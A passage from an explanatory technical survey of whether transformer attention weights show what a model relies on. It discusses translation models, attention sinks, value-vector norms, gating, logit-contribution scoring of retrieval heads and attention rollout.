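The strongest evidence is the value vectors, which show how a head can add almost nothing from the source. The five training runs make it unlikely that this happened by chance. It is less certain that the models use this mechanism when the prefix is enough, because the detailed evidence comes from a single sentence and the noise test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, not the effect of removing the source.

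Across the whole test set, Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often words of each type put more than half of their attention on the final tokens. Prepositions and similar words did so 49.1% of the time, particles 33.9% and numbers 6.8%, as one would expect if grammar and set phrases let the model do without the source. Other figures fit this explanation less well. Auxiliary verbs (4.5%) and determiners (9.4%) are also function words but ranked near the bottom, and nouns (24%) ranked well above verbs (12.4%). These counts of attention don't measure how much each word depended on the prefix.

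A direct test would have been to stop the heads from attending to the final tokens during translation and see whether the output changed. The masking in the table applied only to the extraction of links. Blocking a position with an empty value vector removes no content, but its share of attention would go to the other source words, adding source information that the model had not been using. If reliance is defined as the effect of removal, the model may therefore rely heavily on the end token, even though the token only limits how much source information gets through.

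So the weights partly explain these predictions, but only together with the value vectors. The value vectors are needed to tell that a weight of 0.8 on the end token means the model is taking little from the source. They have to be checked for each model, because the position that receives this weight varied between training runs.

### What a sum of 1 cannot show

The switch is an extreme case of the limit described in the first section. A cross-attention head's weights over the source sum to 1 no matter how much the prefix matters. The prefix reaches the prediction through the residual connection, which has no attention weight. If every source value vector shrank to a tenth of its length, a head would add a tenth as much from the source, but its weights would stay the same. Pooling over more heads or layers doesn't help, because each head's weights sum to 1.

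A measure of the split between source and prefix therefore has to come from outside the weights. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, obtained one from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed for image classifiers. It starts from the logit of the predicted token, treats it as a total of 1, and passes that total backwards through the network. At each layer, every unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, so nothing is lost on the way:

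$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j^{(l+1)}$$

In the version they used, a unit divides its relevance in proportion to the positive inputs only. If three inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For operations that are not simple sums, such as the softmax, a linear approximation supplies the proportions. At each decoder layer, part of the relevance passes through cross-attention into the encoder and continues down to the source tokens, while the rest continues down to the prefix. At the bottom, the shares of all the tokens add up:

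$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

This total must also be 1, but unlike the total of the cross-attention weights, it covers both the source and the prefix. At the first step there is no prefix, so the source's share is 1 by definition.

Voita and colleagues applied the measure to English-French transformers, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation went on and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data had higher source shares. When the researchers gave the decoder the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, even just one token, the source's share dropped at every position. The drop was smallest for a model trained to improve its own complete translations instead of predicting the next word of a human translation. This is consistent with earlier work, which had found that such training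 reduces hallucinations (fluent translations that have little to do with the source). *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) applies relevance propagation in the same way to systems that learn without translated sentence pairs.

Voita and colleagues' results on the end token seem to contradict those of Ferrando and Costa-jussà. They found that the end token had the largest share of relevance of any source token, and suggest that it may help the decoder judge the distance to the end of the sentence or the tone of the whole. The two studies used different language pairs, so both may be right about their own models. The calculation could also explain part of the conflict. To compare source tokens, Voita and colleagues divided each token's relevance by the source's total at that step, so a token that dominates whenever the source hardly matters would score highly.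 Relevance also passes through the softmax, so a token may receive some for attracting attention, whatever its value vector contains.

The paper also cites earlier findings that hallucinating translation models put almost all of their attention on the end token and punctuation. This fits the idea of a switch, but also a model that failed to find anything useful in the source.

Relevance shares also have weaknesses. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because the heatmaps did not look reasonable when negative contributions had equal weight. That choice selects for plausibility, and it means that the influence of a source word that counted against the chosen translation is not counted. The shares also can't represent redundancy, because they always sum to 1. If "gentlemen" would follow from either the source or the prefix alone, removing one of them changes little, but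 the shares don't show this. The section on mixing between layers covers ALTI+, a later method that also measures reliance on both the source and the prefix.

### Changing the weights at one step

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested attention by altering the weights. They reasoned that if the highest weight explains why a model chose a word, the model should choose a different word when the highest weight is moved elsewhere. In their opening example, a German-English model translates "verfügbar" as "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar". When they removed all attention from that word and gave most of it to "alle" ("everyone"), the model still produced "accessible".

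Their model was a recurrent network with a single attention mechanism. They changed the attention weights at only one step at a time, so that later words were unaffected, and counted how often the output word stayed the same. The translations contained 139,465 tokens, of which 68% were function words such as "the" and "is", counting punctuation and the end token as function words.

| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
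|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them so that another word is highest | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the highest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the highest | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the highest, spread the rest evenly | 86% | 86% |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone cannot reliably explain the model's decisions. They add that 68% and 21% are lower bounds, because other weights they did not try might have preserved more words.

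For content words, though, the table looks rather favourable to attention. In 79% of cases, none of the three misleading patterns preserved the word, and removing the single most attended source position was enough to change it in 83%. If reliance is the effect of removal, the model relied on that position for most of its content words. Some of the exceptions are easy to explain. The content words that most often survived included "course", "bit" and "states", which tend to complete phrases such as "of course", "a little bit" and "United States", so the model can predict them from the preceding words of the translation.

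Attention weights are often misleading for function words. Half of these words stayed the same when the model attended equally to every source word, so a high weight on a particular source word often had no bearing on the choice. The end token stayed the same in 94% of cases, so Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to find out why a translation stopped too early. Voita and colleagues' finding that the source's share drops sharply for this token supports that advice.

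The row of zeros is harder to interpret. Commas were the only function words that survived it, which suggests that the others need at least a general representation of the source. But the decoder had never received an empty source vector in training, so it may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's transformers, by contrast, had learned during training to produce a nearly empty vector.

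All of these figures also depend on a coarse criterion. A word counts as unchanged if it is still the most probable, even if its probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.4. The test therefore probably understates how much the attended words mattered, because it misses declines that a measure based on log-probability, like the top-k drop, would detect.

### Teaching another model with attention maps

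More recently, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention maps are useful to a second model. The idea is that a map which captures how a teacher model connects source and translation should help a student model translate. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues used eight attribution methods to compute source-target maps from large teacher models, then trained small students on 220,000 sentence pairs per language. Before the softmax, they added the map to the student's attention scores, multiplied the two, averaged them, or replaced the scores with the map.

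Using maps from the Marian-MT models in the students' encoders raised BLEU by up to 20.0 points for German, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic, all into English. Average attention was among the best methods, as was value zeroing, which measures how much a vector changes when one token's value vector is set to zero. Most gradient methods helped less.

The same maps rarely helped in cross-attention, even though a map of source against target would seem to suit it. The largest gain was 4.7 BLEU points, from a gradient method. Maps of average attention lowered BLEU in all twelve combinations of language and insertion method, by as much as 27.1 points.

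The failure does not show that cross-attention is uninformative. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the reference translation and gave them to the students at test time as well, so each map contains information about the answer. An encoder processes the whole map at once, including the parts that belong to words the student has not yet written, which probably accounts for some of the gain. In cross-attention, the fifth row of the map belongs to the fifth word of the reference, so the row no longer fits if the student has written something different by then. The researchers' main hypothesis is that this mismatch, which does not depend on whether the teacher's attention was faithful, caused the failure.

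They also ran a version closer to a test of faithfulness, with maps and targets from the teacher's own translations. For German, attention maps in the encoder raised the student's BLEU score against the teacher's output from 54.55 to 75.4. This version still has the information leak, however. The researchers also trained a separate transformer to predict each kind of map from the sentence pair. The better it could identify the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target word, the more that kind of map had helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The methods may therefore rank as they do because some maps are easier for a transformer to imitate, as attention maps naturally are.

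In mBART, the larger of the teachers, average attention gave the last source token the highest score for nearly every target word. For German, three of the four ways of inserting these maps lowered BLEU slightly, while multiplication raised it by 12.9 points. Value zeroing with the same teacher raised it by 25.3 points. If the last token's value vector is close to zero, as in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's models, zeroing it would change little, and value zeroing would correctly give the token a low score. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not measure the value vectors, so this remains a guess.

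### When source and prefix share one softmax

In a decoder-only translation model, one softmax covers both the source and the translation so far, so the source's share of a head's attention can vary, which it can't in cross-attention. However, that share partly reflects length. If a head gives every position the same score and the source has 20 tokens, the source gets 80% of the attention after five tokens of translation and 50% after twenty, ignoring the instructions. Voita and colleagues found that the source's influence does decline over the course of a translation, but attention in a decoder-only model would show a decline whether or not the influence had changed. Comparing the source's share with the share it would get from equal scores corrects for length, but not for the attention that goes to a sink.

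Attention to the prefix is also ambiguous. By the time the model predicts "gentlemen", the vector at "ladies" may contain information that earlier layers copied from "Kolleginnen". A head that attends to "ladies" then receives some source information indirectly. The same happens in an encoder-decoder model, where cross-attention adds source information to every position of the prefix. Self-attention to the prefix therefore doesn't measure reliance on the prefix alone in either design.

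The end of the source sentence may also play a different role in decoder-only models. In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole sentence, so the model loses little if the last position stores almost no information. In a typical decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the final punctuation mark is the first position that can represent the complete source. A high weight on it could mean that the head is drawing little information from the source, or that it is drawing on a summary of the source stored there. Distinguishing the two again requires examining the value vectors or running an experiment that blocks attention to that position.

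## What a weight moves: value vectors, attention sinks and the direction of the output

Value vectors matter in every transformer, not only in translation models. Applying the output matrix to each value vector separately, instead of to their weighted sum, leaves a head's output unchanged:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W_O$$

Here x_j is the vector at position j as it enters the layer, and f(x_j) is what the head would add to position i if it gave position j all of its attention. If f(x_j) is very short, position j adds almost nothing to position i even when its attention weight is large, as with the end token in translation.

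### Measuring the length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each position by the length, or norm, of the vector that the head actually adds:

$$\|a_{i,j}\, f(x_j)\| = a_{i,j}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

They applied this to BERT, an encoder-only model from Google, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator tokens that mark the end of a paragraph, but that changing those weights made no difference to the predictions. This is because separator tokens have short transformed vectors, which tend to be shortest where the weights are largest. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

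For ordinary tokens, attention weight and vector length are almost unrelated. Lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so correcting for length will often make only a modest difference when comparing two ordinary words. The correction is more systematic for common words, because rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights showed no such pattern (0.06). BERT takes less information from words like "the" by shortening their vectors, and raw attention weights don't reflect this.

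Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from a German-English translation model. In the best layer, switching from weights to norms reduced the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% for predicted words and from 29.8% to 25.0% for input words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà later got slightly larger improvements just by ignoring the final tokens, so most of the benefit of norms in translation may come from those tokens.

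To measure the combined effect of several heads, one has to sum their vectors before taking the norm. Two heads can contribute opposite vectors from the same position, and these cancel out even if each has a large norm.

### Why softmax produces sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, even when no token it can attend to is useful. If the head spread its weights evenly, it would add an average of all the value vectors, which is mostly noise. An attention sink avoids this because its key attracts a large weight while its value vector contributes little. In a decoder-only model, the first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it.

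*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a sink must form in one class of tasks, where a model has to leave its output at a default on most inputs and compute something only when a trigger appears. Small softmax models trained on such a task developed sinks, and the sinks disappeared when the researchers replaced softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1. The proof doesn't imply that every head has a sink. In a model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer put almost no weight on the first token.

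If a head does use a sink to add nothing, the sink's value vector must be short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a bound. Suppose the head puts a weight of at least 1 − ε on the sink s, its whole output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then:

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and V = 10, the sink's vector can't be longer than about 1.2.

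But a position that attracts most of the attention doesn't always have a small value vector. Fesser and colleagues describe a second kind of sink, called a broadcast, which has a value vector of ordinary length and from which heads copy the same information to many positions. They looked for both kinds in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. In one large model, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector everywhere. Setting the value vectors of the first group to zero barely changed the model's final representations, but doing the same to the second group disrupted them.

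Language models may have a different mix of the two, but the attention maps look alike in both cases, so it isn't safe to discard every heavily attended position as empty. The same ambiguity came up with the punctuation mark at the end of a source sentence.

### How much of the weight goes to sinks

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured attention in Mistral-7B, an open decoder-only model with 1,024 heads, for 102,400 queries. The queries came from 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, drawn from four novels. Sinks received 60% of the attention weight overall, but the share varied by layer, from 35–39% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2.

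Oskin's broad definition of a sink includes the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any other position that takes more than 5% of the attention in its window. Some of these positions may well contribute content, so the 60% figure can't be read as the share of attention that moves nothing. Only the first token and the first newline had unusually long vectors entering layer 2, several hundred times the length of the median token's.

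About half of the remaining weight went to tokens within 64 tokens of the query. Content words further back received 18.4% of the remaining weight, or about 7% of all attention. Documents in a long prompt are usually far from the answer, so their pooled scores may depend on a small share of the heads' attention.

If a passage contains a sink, its pooled score includes the sink's weight, whatever the passage is about. A document at the start of a prompt can therefore look decisive just because its first token is the sink. Leaving that token out of the document's score easily fixes this.

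Sinks also reduce the weight left for other tokens. Rescaling that remaining weight within each head makes a nearly idle head count as much as an active one, as the earlier example with four heads showed. Oskin found that, in the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over its last 64 tokens harmed the model more than switching the head off. Sink weight therefore cannot be reassigned to other tokens without harm, which is another reason not to rescale within heads when computing an attribution score.

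A head can also be idle without a sink, by spreading its attention over several positions with short value vectors. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of detecting idle heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, choosing a new set for each input, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The most reliable criterion was the average length of a head's output relative to that of other heads in its layer. A criterion based on attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the idle heads.

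### Models built to avoid sinks

Several recent designs give a head another way to add nothing. One is a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes its use in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. For head h with the learned constant s_h:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\exp(s_h) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

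As *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) points out, this is equivalent to adding an imaginary position that absorbs weight but has no value vector. In the first section's example, three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 received weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a constant of 3, they would receive 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The weights on real tokens now add up to only 0.36, which shows how far the head is switched on.

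Another design is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates. The best one computes a separate gate for every entry of every head's output from the vector at the current position. It reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Other gates were less effective:

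| Type of gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| One gate per entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 7.3% |
| The same gates for all heads | 30.1% |
| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink mostly disappears only when each head can shut off its own output in response to the current token. This supports the idea that sinks are a way for heads to shut off their output.

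But removing sinks does not make the weights a better measure of reliance. In a model with a sink, an idle head is often visible in the attention map. In a gated model, the same head may put a weight of 0.6 on a sentence in the context while a gate of 0.05 removes nearly all of its output. The average gate value in the best version was 0.116. Anyone who pools weights from such a model should first multiply them by the gates or, if each entry of the value vectors has its own gate, apply the gates to those vectors.

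Gates may also not remove every kind of sink. In the vision models that Fesser and colleagues studied, gating eliminated empty sinks but increased the number of sinks that broadcast information. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gating on sinks in models of about a million parameters, though results at that size are weak evidence about large models.

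These designs seem likely to spread for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Qiu and colleagues found that gating improved the model's predictions and made training more stable. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) compared models of up to 350 million parameters and found that combining a learned constant with a gate gave the lowest prediction errors. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, also covers changes to the softmax function and to pre-training.

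Rizwan and colleagues describe a further complication in Kimi K3, a large Chinese model that already uses gated attention. In 69 of its 93 layers, linear attention condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. These layers have no softmax weights, so an average over "all layers" would cover only the other 24.

### From length to direction

A long vector can still be irrelevant to the token that the model predicts. As the first section explained, a token's logit is a sum that includes one term for each head. If u_y is the part of the model's final matrix that belongs to token y, position j contributes the following amount to a head's term:

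$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \big(a_{i,j}\, f(x_j)\big) = a_{i,j}\,\big(u_y \cdot f(x_j)\big)$$

Attention to position j makes y more likely if f(x_j) points in the same direction as u_y, and less likely if it points the opposite way. If the two vectors are at a right angle, φ is zero no matter how long f(x_j) is. Ferrando and colleagues divided the attention terms this way. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) presents LOCOS, a method that uses these contributions to find the heads that retrieve information from the context.

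In a made-up example, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage from which the model has to infer the right answer, the name "Yuki". Head A gives the position a weight of 0.30, but its output is at a right angle to the direction for "Yuki", so it adds about 0 to that name's logit. Head B gives the position a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of "Yuki" by 3.7, all else being equal. Attention-based scores would rank head A higher, and a norm-based score could too, since head A's output may be long. The example doesn't show how often real heads differ this much.

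Within a single head, attention weights rank positions correctly when the dot product u_y · f(x_j) is positive and about the same at every position. The weights can mislead when the dot product varies between positions, or when a score compares heads whose outputs have different effects.

### Retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval heads" for heads that copy from a long context. To find these heads, they hid a short statement (the "needle") in a long text and had the model repeat it. A head gets credit when the token it attends to most is inside the needle and the model produces that same token.

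For this kind of copying, attention seems to be a good guide. Oskin selected the sixteen heads in Mistral-7B whose attention to earlier text best predicted the model's next token. Thirteen of them, all in layers 15 to 22, were selected on both halves of the test novels. A simple rule that copies whatever followed the word these heads attended to matched the model's predictions better than any of the rules that chose an earlier occurrence without attention.

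The criterion fails when the model doesn't copy its answer from the context. Questions in the NoLiMa benchmark share few or no words with the needle, so a model has to understand the needle to answer them. On these questions the best head's retrieval score fell from 0.97 to 0.03, because the token the head attended to was rarely the token the model produced.

LOCOS replaces this criterion with logit contributions. For a needle of n tokens in a context of N, a head's score at one answer token is:

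$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The second term is the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. In Gema and colleagues' worked example, which also uses invented numbers, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the logit and 12 average tokens from elsewhere add 0.23. They average the difference between the two terms over all answer tokens in trials that the model gets right.

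To test the scores, they ablated the highest-ranked heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They replaced each head's query with a constant average, so that its attention no longer depended on the question and became roughly even. They then scored the models on 800 new NoLiMa trials using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.401 to 0.000 after ablation of the top 50 LOCOS heads, and to 0.292 after ablation of the top 50 heads by Wu and colleagues' criterion. Ablating random heads made little difference.

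The damage was fairly specific to retrieval, since the models could still do arithmetic and recall facts from memory. It also carried over to other tasks. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. But on MuSiQue, ablating the heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' criterion did more damage than ablating those chosen by LOCOS in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

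### How much of the gain comes from direction

Unlike the older criterion, LOCOS uses the direction of the output and compares the needle with the rest of the context. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues built a control that makes the same comparison but uses the attention weight a in place of the contribution φ. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the control's top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L to 0.148, about halfway between the older criterion's 0.292 and LOCOS's 0.000. Roughly half of the improvement in this model therefore came from the comparison, which can be made with attention weights alone.

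Results in the other models were mixed. In this table, a lower score means that the method found heads that mattered more:

| Model | Heads ablated | LOCOS | Attention-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

LOCOS also did better on Gemma-3-12B, and the two were comparable on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B the control was better at both 20 and 50 heads. Gema and colleagues conclude that direction mainly makes the selection more reliable, since only LOCOS caused a severe or total collapse in all six models. That seems fair, but it is a weaker claim than the headline comparison with 0.292 suggests. Attention weights can identify important heads quite well if one compares the right positions.

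Removing heads chosen for supporting the answer could be expected to hurt the answer, so as a check the researchers ablated the heads with the most negative scores. Performance stayed near normal. They take these to be heads that support the answer from text outside the needle. The check is less decisive than it looks, because a head also gets a negative score if what it reads in the needle counts against the answer, and removing such a head would not be expected to do harm.

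The ablation changes only where the selected heads attend. It shows that their attention to particular positions mattered, which is compatible with both methods. Because it tests heads in groups and doesn't change the text, it doesn't establish that φ predicts the effect of deleting a passage.

### What the direct path leaves out

A logit contribution counts only the direct path from a head to the output, as if no later layer processed what the head added. Gema and colleagues identify three sources of error. The final normalization rescales the vector, which matters little when comparing heads at the same step. Later attention heads may move, amplify or cancel the information. Later feed-forward blocks may also transform it, so a vector that at first had no effect on the answer may become important. Heads in early layers have the most processing after them, so their scores are the most likely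 to be misleading.

A tuned lens, which is a learned linear correction for each layer, can account for some of this, but not for the feed-forward blocks. The researchers tried it on Gemma-3-27B to see whether the direct-path assumption explained why the attention-only control had done better. The correction closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but when they ablated only a few, the corrected scores did worse than the uncorrected ones. They conclude that the assumption doesn't fully explain the result, and that attention in this model contains information about important heads that neither version of the score captures.

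They also compared LOCOS with a direct intervention on single heads. They ran the model with the needle removed or scrambled, inserted one head's output from a normal run, and measured how far this restored the preference for the right answer. Both methods mostly ranked heads in late layers highest, but their top ten lists shared only two heads for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. The scores are therefore better evidence about a group of heads than about any single head. One reason for the small overlap may be that other heads compensate when a single head changes.

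Because earlier layers mix information across positions, φ also measures the contribution of a position rather than of the word originally there. The next section discusses this problem.

### Why a head attends where it does

Logit contributions take the attention weights as given. To explain the weights themselves, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the scores that go into the softmax. Their work at Anthropic uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's internal vectors as sums of "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. If features d_f are active at the query position with strengths s_f, and features d_g at the key position with strengths t_g, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

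$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{f}\sum_{g} s_f\, t_g\,(W_Q d_f)\cdot(W_K d_g) + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder includes constant terms and whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms in the sum show which concepts attracted the attention.

For example, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt whose first sentence mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and whose second breaks off at the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". An attention map can show that heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally". The breakdown also shows that they do so because "Sally" is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This required altering 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other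 heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads normally take over when some stop attending to the name.

The example also shows an influence that attention weights at the final position do not measure. An earlier head had copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which helped later heads find the name. Deleting the first "Aunt" might therefore change the prediction, even if the heads at the final position put all their weight on "Sally".

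In another example, the model judges whether a banana is a given colour, yellow or red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and a different set does so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the given one. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in the queries of these heads shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The word "banana" attracts attention in both cases, but from different heads, so an average over heads could give it much the same score for opposite answers.

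The method's features don't represent the distance between two positions, which also affects the scores in many current models. More importantly, the method explains the score of each pair of positions separately, while an attention weight also depends on the scores at all the competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores, but have to look through them by hand to find which ones mattered.

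## Mixing between layers: rollout, decomposition and the evidence from speech models

In the Aunt Sally example, an early head had copied information from the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" before later heads read from that position. This kind of copying happens throughout a transformer, and researchers call it context mixing. At the start, the vector at position 5 represents only the fifth token. The first layer adds information from other positions, and each later layer adds information from positions that are already mixed. A head in layer 20 that gives position 5 a weight of 0.8 is therefore reading a mixture, which can include information from any of the first five tokens in a decoder-only model, or from the whole text in an encoder.

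Averaging attention weights over layers treats all attention to position 5 as attention to token 5. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that many earlier studies had made this assumption without testing it.

### How much of a token stays at its position

To test the assumption, Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each vector inside the 12-layer model BERT responded to a tiny change in each input token. They defined a token's contribution to a vector as its share of the total response. The token originally at a position contributed a median of 30.6% to the vector there after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions.

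The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so the other tokens contributed about 1.6% each on average, compared with the original token's 10.7%. A linear map trained to reconstruct the input from the last layer's vectors picked out the right token of the sentence 93% of the time, so a vector can evidently identify its token even when it consists mostly of context.

Most of that context came from nearby tokens. Mixing should therefore distort scores for whole sentences or passages less than scores for single words, because much of it probably happens within the passage, and a sum over the passage's tokens still includes it.

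Brunner and colleagues also proved something about single heads: the output of a head doesn't always determine its attention weights. A value vector in BERT has 64 entries. In a text of more than 64 tokens, some value vectors must therefore be combinations of others, and different weights can give the same result. For example, suppose the third of three value vectors is the average of the first two. Then:

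$$0.2\,v_1 + 0.2\,v_2 + 0.6\,v_3 = 0.5\,v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$$

Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 have the same effect as weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For a text of 512 tokens, a head's weights could shift in at least 447 independent directions, within limits, without changing its output.

"Effective attention" subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights peak at the separator tokens, but the effective weights do not. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens have short transformed vectors.

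*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a model computes its weights. They come from a softmax over queries and keys of limited size, so the model may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights, depending on the size of the keys. This is a fair objection to the claim that the weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't justify reading them as reliance. If we block the third position in the example, the other two weights rescale to 0.5 each and the output stays the same. The head did not rely on that position at all, despite its weight of 0.6, because its content was also available elsewhere.

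### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing attention back to the input tokens with nothing but the weights. Their main method, attention rollout, starts by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix W, whose row i contains the weights that position i gives to every position. An attention block adds its output to the vectors V that enter it. If we leave out the value and output matrices, the result is V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this makes every row sum to 1 again, and multiplying the layers together gives the rollout matrix R:

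$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Take a decoder-only model with two layers and a text of two tokens. The first token can attend only to itself. The second gives the first a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, and keeps the rest for itself. After averaging with the identity, these weights become 0.3 and 0.1, and the product is:

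$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.37 & 0.63\end{pmatrix}$$

Rollout gives the first token a score of 0.37. Of this, 0.1 comes from the second position's attention to the first in layer 2, and 0.27 comes from layer 1 and remains after layer 2. The plain mean of the two weights is 0.40, so the methods nearly agree in this example.

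Rollout and the plain mean differ more when information travels through a third position. Suppose a position in the question gives a document token a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, and the answer position gives that question position a weight of 0.6 in layer 2. The plain mean gives the document token 0 because the answer position never attends to it directly. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, which gives 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Unlike an average over layers, rollout also takes their order into account. If the two steps happen in the opposite order, it gives the token 0, which is correct because the question position held nothing from the document when the answer position attended to it.

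Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant called attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow from a late position back to each input token. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square. *AtMan* (2023), a paper on explaining the outputs of large models, rules out attention flow for such models because it requires too much computation.

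To test the two methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder with six layers of eight heads to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then correlated these changes with the attention scores for 2,000 sentences. In the final layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

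This gain is less impressive than it looks, because raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69. The first layer is the only one where a position still corresponds to a token, so the result supports the theory of mixing more than it supports rollout. The advantage was also much smaller on a real language model. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews, the final-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

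### What rollout leaves out

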